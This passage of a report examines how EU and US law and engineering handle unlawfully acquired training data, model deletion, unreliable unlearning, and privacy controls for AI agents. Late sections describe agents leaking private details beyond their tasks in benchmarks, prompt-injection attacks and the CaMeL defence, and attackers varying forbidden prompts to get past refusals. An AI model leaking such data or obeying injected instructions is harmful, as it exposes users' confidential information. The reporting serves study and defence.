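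The word "automatically" seems too strong, because the weighing of interests remains. But noyb is right that the safeguards in the article add little, because the duties it refers to already apply to all processing. The Commission's original proposal went further on one of them by including an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Council's text refers to the ordinary right, under which a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds. The point about large companies is also persuasive. As Schneier observed about use rules in general, loosening one immediately applies to everything a company has stored, so the companies that have kept the most data benefit most.

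Article 88bis deals with the legal ground for processing, a separate requirement from purpose limitation. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Digi* that the GDPR's principles apply cumulatively, so the mattress shop would presumably still have to show that selling its chats was compatible with customer support. A developer might reply that the new article is itself a law permitting the new purpose, which would make the compatibility test unnecessary. Adding a sentence to the final text could rule out that argument.

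Two less conspicuous changes might do more to loosen purpose limitation, and one concerns research. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would exempt companies from the compatibility test when they reuse data for scientific research, including research that serves commercial interests. It would require a case-by-case assessment, and a company could not simply call its work research. CNIL is currently more demanding. It generally expects private projects to be new, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and reproducible, and a chatbot for mattress customers would not meet all five criteria.

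The other concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that European privacy regulators objected and the member states kept the existing definition. But the member states added an article under which pseudonymised data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The shop would still need a lawful reason to sell its chats, but purpose limitation would no longer apply to what the developer did with them, as long as the developer could not tell who the customers were. That condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Lermen and colleagues' agent could already name many forum users from their posts, and a chat about a slipped disc and a hospital stay contains plenty of clues.

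*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be right, since the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, also objects, complaining in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from simplification.

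The package would also make violations of the existing rule harder to discover. Companies must currently report a data breach to the regulator unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the Council's position, Cornelißen explains, they would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and could more easily refuse people's unfounded or excessive requests to see their data. The Hungarian regulator learned about Digi's forgotten database from a breach report that Digi sent after a well-meaning hacker pointed out the fault. Under the new threshold, Digi might not have had to send it.

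## Does unlawful acquisition taint a model that is already trained?

Digi could end its breach by deleting a database. But a company that trains a model on data it had no right to hold can delete every file and still have the model. If the law lets the company keep it, the company may face only a fine for breaking a rule on acquisition. Making the company destroy the model may be far out of proportion when only a few thousand of its billions of training records were acquired unlawfully.

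European regulators mainly ask whether the model still contains personal data. The FTC has ordered several companies to destroy their models. In a copyright case against Anthropic, a judge accepted the company's defence for training on books but not for keeping a library of pirated copies.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Suppose the mattress shop sells its 400,000 support chats to a developer without any legal ground, and the developer trains a language model on them. In December 2024, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* set out what should happen next, in reply to questions from the Irish regulator.

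The first question was whether such a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that a language model stores only numerical relationships between fragments of words, so unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the model. The EDPB disagreed, reasoning that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a form unlike the original text but still retrievable.

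Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model and very unlikely that the data could appear in the model's answers, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. A model that only a company's staff can access may need less testing than one that anybody can download. A model designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

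The developer has to provide the evidence, including how it chose and filtered its sources and how the model performed against known attacks. Passing those tests proves resistance only to the attacks tried. If the documents do not show that the developer took effective measures, the regulator may find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything. The burden belongs with the developer, since an inspector would struggle to find the slipped-disc chat in the weights. In *Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn calls the standard high and warns that national regulators may apply the opinion differently.

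### Three scenarios for the mattress shop's chats

The opinion then considers who uses the model after the unlawful training:

1. **The developer runs the model, which still contains personal data.** The regulator decides case by case how far the first breach affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when the regulator weighs that interest against people's rights.
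2. **Another company, such as a bank, runs the model, which still contains personal data.** The bank has to make an appropriate check of where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The riskier its own use, the more thorough the check should be.
3. **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it.** The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training should not affect its use.

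The third scenario protects the woman with the slipped disc, because nobody can extract her chat from the model. But it does little to deter other developers from taking data unlawfully, since they can keep the benefit as long as nobody can extract the data from their models.

In all three scenarios, regulators can act against the original training. The measures listed in the opinion include a fine, deletion of the data set and, if proportionate, deletion of the model. The opinion does not explain how deleting an anonymous model is consistent with its statement that the use of such a model should be unaffected.

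To judge whether a measure is proportionate, regulators may consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Considering cost favours the largest developers. A regulator could easily justify deleting a small model that its developer can rebuild in a weekend, but would struggle to justify deleting a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars in development costs over one batch of unlawfully acquired chats.

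### The Italian fine on OpenAI

European authorities have so far used the opinion more as guidance than as a basis for punishment. Dale Sunderland of the Irish Data Protection Commission expected it to help the commission deal with companies about to launch models in the EU and with the many complaints about AI it had received. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. No European regulator appears to have ordered a developer to delete a large language model.

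Three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion, the Italian regulator announced the best-known penalty for training, a €15 million fine on OpenAI. It imposed the fine partly because OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal ground for using personal data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The regulator also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media but let OpenAI keep the models.

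On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, so any national regulator could act. The Italian regulator notified OpenAI of its accusations on 26 January 2024. Three weeks later the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

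The Italian regulator argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland. She therefore did not need to decide whether OpenAI had trained its models unlawfully.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, a trade press article, argues that the rule gives companies a reason to set up in whichever country suits them. The incentive is real, but OpenAI is a doubtful example because, according to the judgment, it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian regulator first acted against it.

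*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is slightly too harsh, since the Italian regulator also fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, though mainly for how it ran the service.

### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC has gone further than European regulators. In several cases it has issued a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model because of how the company obtained the training data. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits.

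| Company | What the FTC accused it of | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy (2019) | Deceptively collecting Facebook data through a personality quiz, mostly about friends of the people who took it | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it |
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | Misleading users about face recognition, and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, faceprints made without consent, and face recognition models developed with users' photos |
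| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Collecting data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The unlawfully collected data, and any models or algorithms built with it |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and any models or algorithms derived from them |

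Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He pointed out that the agency had previously let companies keep technology built on data they had obtained improperly.

Rite Aid's case is a little different because the main complaint was about how the company used the images. The FTC's order combined the destruction of what the company had built with a rule on use, which banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

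The agency relied mostly on the companies' word that they had complied. Everalbum and WW had to confirm the destruction in sworn statements. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received its images to delete them. There is no public sign that FTC technicians inspected anyone's servers afterwards.

The Cambridge Analytica case had already shown how weak such assurances can be. Facebook asked for the quiz data to be deleted in 2015 and received written certifications that it had been. In 2018 Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed, which Cambridge Analytica denied. The company was bankrupt by the time the FTC issued its order.

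An order to destroy models may also come too late to harm the company. Everalbum, which had moved into selling face recognition under the name Paravision, said its newest model no longer used the app's photos. If so, the company destroyed models it had already replaced, after the photos had helped it enter the business.

The FTC has continued to use the remedy against data brokers. In 2024 it ordered Avast to delete the browsing records it had passed to its subsidiary, along with any products or algorithms the subsidiary had derived from them. In January 2025 it finalised an order requiring the location broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historical location data and products built on it. Comparable orders since then are hard to find. The OkCupid settlement of March 2026 bound only the dating service and its owner, so it could not require Clarifai to destroy anything trained on the users'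 photographs.

None of these orders involved a large general-purpose model. Destroying one would affect thousands of customers who did nothing wrong, and it might not work. If the developer has published the weights, other people will have copies. If it has trained a newer model on the old one's answers, the newer model may have learned from the unlawful data without being trained on the files directly. An order covering anything "derived" from the data could reach the newer model, but an inspector would need good training records to prove the connection.

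### Bought books and pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). The case depended on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copy serves a new purpose and does not replace the original in the market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup treated how Anthropic had obtained its books and what it had done with them as separate questions.

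Alsup held that training was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library. He held that this was not fair use, and that buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier piracy.

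That left Anthropic facing a trial over the library. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful. The theoretical maximum for the roughly 480,000 books that eventually qualified was about $72 billion.

On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). The payment covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each before costs. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. One objector wanted the AI models deleted as well, but the judge ruled that this went beyond what the settlement could provide.

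It is unclear whether Claude was trained on the pirated books. AP (2026) describes the payment as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude, but Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of the two libraries was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. The judge quotes this statement and does not report any test of it, though she notes that both sides had exchanged extensive evidence before they settled. If the statement is true, destroying Claude would have removed none of the books covered by the settlement.

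Destroying the files may take some time. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own suits, in which the files are probably evidence. By early September, three law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had appealed over the terms, including the exclusion of books without registered copyrights. These appeals seem unlikely to test Alsup's distinction between training and piracy, because the settlement ended the case before a higher court could review it.

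The settlement still gave an acquisition rule more force than most privacy penalties have. Digi's fine was 77 cents per person affected, whereas Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book. The difference comes mainly from copyright law, which sets damages for each work and lets owners sue together. But the payment was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in September 2025. A developer in a hurry might consider that an acceptable price for a library.

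### Meta's different result

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it too had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim. Alsup had treated the downloading as a separate wrong, but Chhabria thought it had to be judged in light of its purpose, which was training. On this approach, a lawful use can excuse the acquisition.

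Chhabria's ruling was narrow. He thought that training on books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta won because these plaintiffs had not produced evidence of that harm. Meta had downloaded pirated books with file-sharing software that can also upload, and he left open a claim that it had shared the books with others in the process.

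Neither ruling binds other judges. Under Alsup's approach, a developer has good reason to buy its books even if it is sure that training is fair use. Chhabria's approach gives it less reason to care where a file came from, but more reason to worry about how the finished model affects authors' sales.

A court's power to order a model destroyed may depend on whether the model's weights count as a copy. American copyright law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI. Two European courts gave opposite answers in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models had memorised the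 lyrics and could reproduce them. Both courts could be right about the facts, since the models and the evidence of memorisation differed.

### Clearview keeps its database

Clearview AI broke acquisition rules on a much larger scale than any of these companies. It sold its face-search service mainly to police. It had copied about three billion photographs from the web for the service by early 2020 and more than 30 billion by 2024, and it computed faceprints from them without asking anyone's permission.

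European regulators decided that this was unlawful and ordered Clearview to stop. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Britain also fined the company £7.5 million, but a tribunal cancelled the penalty in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back.

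No regulator has announced that Clearview has paid its fines. The company has no office in the EU, so regulators have little to seize there, and it maintains that European law does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, hoping that the risk of arrest while travelling would make them comply after the fines had failed to.

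In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law that forbids companies to collect people's faceprints without consent. The law regulates acquisition, but the May 2022 settlement mostly restricted use. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals anywhere in the country access to its faceprint database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. It could still sell access to federal agencies and to police in other states, and it kept the photographs. Illinois residents could ask the company to block their faces from search results, but they had to send it a photograph to do so.

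In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. Clearview could not afford to pay damages, so the settlement promises the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. They will receive more if Clearview does well, and it would presumably do so by selling more searches of their faces.

The use restriction did at least some good, because it kept the tool off the private market, where shops, landlords and stalkers could have used it. American courts could enforce it against Clearview, an American company. The European orders had much stricter terms, but European authorities had no comparable power to enforce them against Clearview.

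Clearview's database consists of separate photographs and faceprints, and the company could delete any it can identify, so technology was not the obstacle in this case. Removing the mattress shop's chats from a trained model is much harder.

### Why unlearning is unreliable

The only sure way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it. Developers use machine unlearning to try to get the same result with less computation. In a common method, the developer trains the model in reverse on the unwanted text, adjusting the weights so that the text becomes less probable. The developer also trains the model normally on other text so that it keeps its general abilities.

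These two aims conflict. Large changes to the weights would damage the model, so the developer keeps the changes small. The model may then stop producing the text but keep most of what it learned from the text.

Zhang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that quantization can undo unlearning. Quantization is a routine way of shrinking a model by rounding its weights to a small number of allowed values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. Rounding the weights to four bits, which allows only 16 values, raised that figure to 83%.

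People quantize models every day, shrinking them to run on cheaper computers, so quantization would surely count under the EDPB's test as a method that someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer could make a model unlearn the shop's chats, question it thoroughly and find nothing, yet a customer who then quantized it might accidentally restore some of them.

Further training can have the same effect. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. On the remaining facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which means that most of the information was still in the weights.

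Filters that block certain answers are more dependable in some ways, but they do not change the model's weights. The EDPB accepts that they can reduce the chance of personal data appearing in answers, but notes that they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

Better algorithms for removing data would also not stop a model from revealing information it learned from other sources. If the woman with the slipped disc described the same hospital stay on a public forum, the model could still reveal it after the developer had perfectly removed her chat. To prevent this, the developer would have to find every other source, including those from which the model could infer the stay. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that policymakers often confuse removing a document from a model's training with preventing the model from producing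 what the document contained.

Developers who plan ahead can reduce the retraining needed for exact removal. One technique is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a small model on each, and combine the models' outputs. To remove a chat, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. This works reasonably well for simple classifiers but less well for language models, which get much of their ability from training on all their data together.

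For large models, a more practical option is to save copies during training and record which data each copy was trained on. If a regulator later finds that the mattress shop had no right to sell its chats, the developer can return to the last copy made before the chats were added and repeat the training from there without them. This would take little retraining if the chats were added near the end, but nearly as much as starting again if they were added at the beginning. The developer would also have to keep the lawful part of the training data, possibly for years, when the GDPR's storage limit would otherwise give it reason to delete any personal data in it.

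## Can software limit what an AI agent reads, remembers and passes on?

Developers cannot reliably remove a record from a trained model, so limits have to apply before training, while the record is still moving between systems. Digi relied on its engineers to apply such limits, and they forgot about the test database. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have worked on databases that refuse queries made for the wrong purpose, and Meta now runs such checks across much of its data. AI agents are harder to control because they collect data as they work and pass it on in their own words.

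### Purposes attached to data

Ordinary access control depends on who is asking. A hospital's database might let nurses, but not accountants, open patient records. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005), Byun, Bertino and Li proposed also checking the purpose of the request. Each data item has a list of permitted purposes and a list of prohibited ones, and every query must include a purpose. The purposes form a tree, so permission for marketing includes marketing by email unless the prohibited list excludes it.

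Suppose a customer lets the mattress shop use her address for deliveries but not for marketing. A delivery query returns every customer's address, and a marketing query returns all of them except hers.

The scheme relies partly on users stating their purpose truthfully. It can tie purposes to jobs, so that a van driver cannot claim to be doing market research, but a manager who handles both deliveries and marketing can state one purpose and pursue the other. It also cannot control the results once the manager has copied them into a spreadsheet.

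### One record inside Meta

Meta's Policy Zones system tracks data after a query retrieves it. The company had good reason to build such a system. In a 2021 internal document, which Motherboard published in 2022, privacy engineers on Meta's advertising team wrote that they could not confidently promise that a particular kind of data would not be used for a particular purpose. Hoofnagle had made a similar complaint about other companies.

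Policy Zones is part of what Meta (2024) calls its Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Its main rule is that any copy or result must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on the data it came from. Meta (2025) illustrates this with data from its messaging apps. Suppose a woman sends a message on Messenger at 21:04. End-to-end encryption can hide the text from Meta, but the company still logs when the message arrived. Engineers have attached the label MESSAGING_DATA to the program that writes this log. A permitted flow then looks like this:

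1. The record enters a queue, which must carry the same label.
2. It moves from the queue to a table in Meta's data warehouse, which must also carry the label.
3. An engineer schedules a daily query to count the messages each user sends. Before the query runs, a program works out which tables it will read and write.
4. A second program checks that the query's purpose is on the label's list of allowed purposes and that the output table has the label.
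5. If so, it issues a cryptographically signed token, and the system that guards the tables lets the query through.

Now suppose another engineer wants to copy the daily counts into a table for choosing advertisements. Advertising is not a purpose on the list, so the query will not run, even if the engineer adds the label to the new table. If only the label had been missing, the software might have added it automatically.

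Meta reports that the system analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. It was expensive to build, and connecting it to the company's other systems took years. A single complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

These controls depend on correct labels. Meta (2026) points out that a column called "age" may hold people's ages or the number of seconds a temporary file has existed, so the name alone isn't enough to choose a label. If the first label is wrong, every later check repeats the mistake. Labels can also spread too far, because any table that touches messaging data inherits the label even if it ends up containing nothing sensitive. Meta therefore lets engineers remove a label in some cases, such as after an expert review or after adding enough statistical noise to hide individuals. The software can't analyse some programs because of how they are written,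 so Meta still keeps the data for those programs separate.

All of this comes from Meta's own descriptions. An auditor with access could check the labels, the blocked queries and the decisions to remove labels, which is far more than Hoofnagle's companies could have offered, but a user can't check any of it. Meta also writes the list of allowed purposes, so it may be able to change the rules the software enforces.

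### What the label misses after training

Meta uses data about messages to train spam filters. The training job inherits the label from the tables it reads and passes it on to the finished filter. If someone tried to use the filter for advertising inside Meta's systems, the check should block it. This is close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want for models in general, though it works only inside one company.

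But the label applies to the whole model. The software checks the training job, not each row of data, so it cannot tell whether the 21:04 message left any trace in the weights. If the woman later withdraws her consent, Meta can drop her rows from the next training run, but the label doesn't help remove them from the current filter.

This hardly matters for a spam filter, which has one job and gives a simple answer, but a general-purpose model trained on data from thousands of sources would inherit all their labels. As with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, there might then be no use that every label allowed, so somebody would have to remove most of the labels before anyone could use the model.

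### Agents without an original purpose

Purpose labels work only if someone can state the purpose when the data arrives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the same assumption in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to keep track of where personal data came from and why it was originally collected. This requirement suits a training set assembled before launch. But an agent gathers much of its data while it works, and there may be no single original purpose to which a regulator could tie the data's later use.

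The mailbox from the first section shows the difficulty. The airline sent its confirmation to record a sale, the clinic wrote to arrange treatment, and the woman's sister wrote because she needed to talk to someone. The travel assistant reads all three messages to book a train. If it sees that the clinic wants patients to bring a companion, it may start searching the sister's messages for dates when she is free. Nobody had that purpose in mind when the woman connected her mailbox. A purpose broad enough to include this search, such as "planning travel", would cover nearly anything in the mailbox.

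Using several agents makes this worse. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a user with one agent for her calendar, another for her finances and a third for browsing the web. Even if each agent uses only the data it needs, a company that runs all three can combine that data, and a single break-in could expose all of it.

### Judging each flow of information

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does not depend on an original purpose, because its test for each flow of information is whether the flow follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty. Changing any one of these can make a flow violate the norms it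 previously followed.

| Parameter | The clinic writes to the woman | The assistant books a hotel | The assistant asks an insurer for a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The woman | The hotel | The insurer |
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Her cancer appointment | Her name and dates | Her cancer appointment |
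| Transmission principle | Medical confidentiality | Only what a booking requires | Either her instruction or the assistant's own initiative |

The insurance quote shows why the fifth parameter matters. Travel insurers often ask about existing illnesses, and a customer who hides one may lose cover. If the woman has read the question and told the assistant to answer it, the disclosure is proper. If the assistant attaches the clinic's letter because it might be useful, the disclosure is improper, even though the first four parameters are the same. A purpose label would probably not distinguish these cases, since the purpose in both is to buy insurance.

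Contextual integrity also applies to acquisition. The sister wrote in confidence to one person, and when the assistant opens her message, the assistant's company becomes a second recipient. It is hard to say whether that is improper. People have long accepted spam filters that scan their mail, but those filters don't remember personal details such as a divorce. The theory relies on settled norms, and few exist yet for personal agents.

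### How often agents leak

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested agents on 246 ordinary web tasks, using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Each task came with material such as an email or a chat that contained both the facts the agent needed and private facts it didn't. A language model checked whether the agent entered any of the unneeded facts on the site. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models often disclosed them. Privacy instructions with worked examples reduced the leaks.

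*CIMemories*, by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), tests AI assistants with long-term memory. The researchers invented people with more than 100 personal details each, stored the details in an assistant's memory, and asked it to do various tasks on each person's behalf. A detail that was essential for one task was inappropriate for another. For example, an assistant might need to mention a diagnosis when writing to a doctor but should leave it out when writing to a landlord. The worst model leaked 69% of the details it should have withheld.

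OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better on any one task, but its leaks added up. It had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different details each time. Even a small risk per task accumulates for any agent with a memory. If the travel assistant has a 1% chance per task of mentioning the clinic when it shouldn't, and each task is independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

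More capable models seem to leak less, but part of the improvement may come from sharing less information overall. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and the weaker Llama 3 70B in about 39%. In *CIMemories*, the models with fewer leaks often left out details that the task required.

The evidence on instructing models to protect privacy is also mixed. Such instructions helped in *AgentDAM*, but the models behind both *PrivacyLens* figures had received them too. In *CIMemories*, models given such instructions tended to share everything or nothing. Green and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaky Thoughts* that longer reasoning made models more careful in their final answers but put more private data into the reasoning text, which a company may log and an attacker may be able to extract.

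These scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show how often the best models of late 2026 leak. Newer models could well leak much less often per task. But people also give newer agents more tasks and more data, and even a low rate can add up to a leak over several years of use.

These benchmarks also measure only what the agent passes on. In *AgentDAM*, an agent that reads every private fact and repeats none of them gets a perfect score, even though the company running it may have logged them all.

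### Giving the agent less

An agent cannot leak data it has never received. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) applies this principle by putting a separate model between the user's data and the agent. That model sees the task, picks out the details the task requires, and passes only those to the agent. It never sees messages from outsiders, so those messages cannot cause it to release more.

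The researchers tested this with an attack in which the other party to a conversation invents a reason for needing private data. An ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data before the attack and 45% during it. With the separate model in place, the agent protected 97% during the attack.

However, the separate model has to predict which information the travel assistant will need. If it withholds the clinic's message, the assistant may again book the wrong day. The assistant could request more information, but each request either interrupts the user or gives an attacker another chance.

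Short retention has a similar drawback. If an agent's memory is erased after thirty days, the agent cannot recall that the woman prefers quiet hotels, so she has to say so again. But short retention limits the accumulation described in *CIMemories*, because the clinic appointment is available for tasks over one month instead of several years.

Narrow access is the easiest of these limits for an outsider to verify, because the mail service, rather than the assistant's developer, records which messages were opened. Deletion from memory is harder to confirm, since copies may remain in summaries and logs.

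### Watching what the agent sends

Another approach lets the agent read widely but checks what it does next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Action control has to operate at the moment the agent acts.

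Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a working version called CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It was mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. It uses two models:

1. The first sees only the user's request, such as "book a hotel for my trip in March", and writes a short program to carry it out.
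2. The second reads the emails and extracts facts from them, such as a date, but cannot use any tools.
3. As the program runs, ordinary software keeps a record of where each fact came from and who may see it.
4. Before the program sends anything, the software compares that record with a written policy. It can block the message or ask the user.

A policy for the travel assistant might let it send dates to any hotel but require the woman's approval before it shares anything else from the clinic's message. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a persuasive email cannot override the rule. The check resembles Policy Zones, except that the labels follow individual facts through a single task.

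CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set covering email, banking and travel, with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss is fairly small, but somebody has to write the policies, and a user who gets ten approval requests a day will probably stop reading them.

Tracking also misses what an agent reveals through its choices. If the assistant books a room beside a cancer hospital every third Monday for six months, the hotel can guess why, even though the assistant has shared none of the text of the clinic's message. To prevent this, the software would have to treat every decision influenced by the message as confidential, and the assistant could then hardly book anything.

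An outsider can read the policy and test it with invented mail, which is much easier than testing a model's discretion. But to check whether the company applied the policy to real users, an inspector would need the company's logs, and therefore its cooperation.

### Servers that keep nothing

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, limits the copies of users' data that Apple itself keeps. An iPhone sends AI requests it cannot handle by itself to an Apple server, which deletes the data after replying. Apple's staff have no remote login that would let them read requests during processing.

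Apple also gives outsiders a way to check this promise. It publishes the software that runs on the servers and records a fingerprint of each version in a public log, which it can add to but not rewrite. Before sending anything, the phone requires cryptographic proof that the server is running a version in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine.

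Researchers can run the software on their own Macs to look for places where data might survive, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. They still have to trust the Apple-designed hardware that produces the proof, and Apple has published only part of the system's source code. Even so, these checks provide much stronger evidence than a privacy policy. The log would also expose an unannounced change to the rule, because a version that kept data would have to appear there before any phone would use it.

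The main drawbacks are in memory and maintenance. The server keeps no data between requests, so the phone has to store whatever the assistant should remember and send it again each time. Engineers can't go back and examine a failed request. The design also doesn't restrict what an assistant tells others. If it sends the clinic's letter to a hotel, the hotel still has a copy after Apple's is deleted.

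A server that keeps nothing also cannot recognise misuse spread over many requests. In 2026 this became a commercial dispute.

### What business customers asked for

Many businesses used Anthropic's models under "zero data retention", meaning the company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required these customers to accept 30 days' storage if they wanted to use the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.

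The stated reason was that some attacks are visible only across multiple requests. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged a conversation, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless the system had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

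These use rules were fairly strict, but many customers did not want Anthropic to hold the data at all. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to businesses who described an "almost allergic reaction". In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work had begun demanding new guarantees, or reducing or ending their use of the models.

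*反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, a hostile Chinese summary of that report by AI寒武纪, describes what each firm did. Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise of zero retention before it would offer Fable to its customers. The chipmaker Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive tasks and moved its supply-chain monitoring to its own Nemotron models. Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, barred staff from using the commercial version of Fable in the cybersecurity software it delivers to clients.

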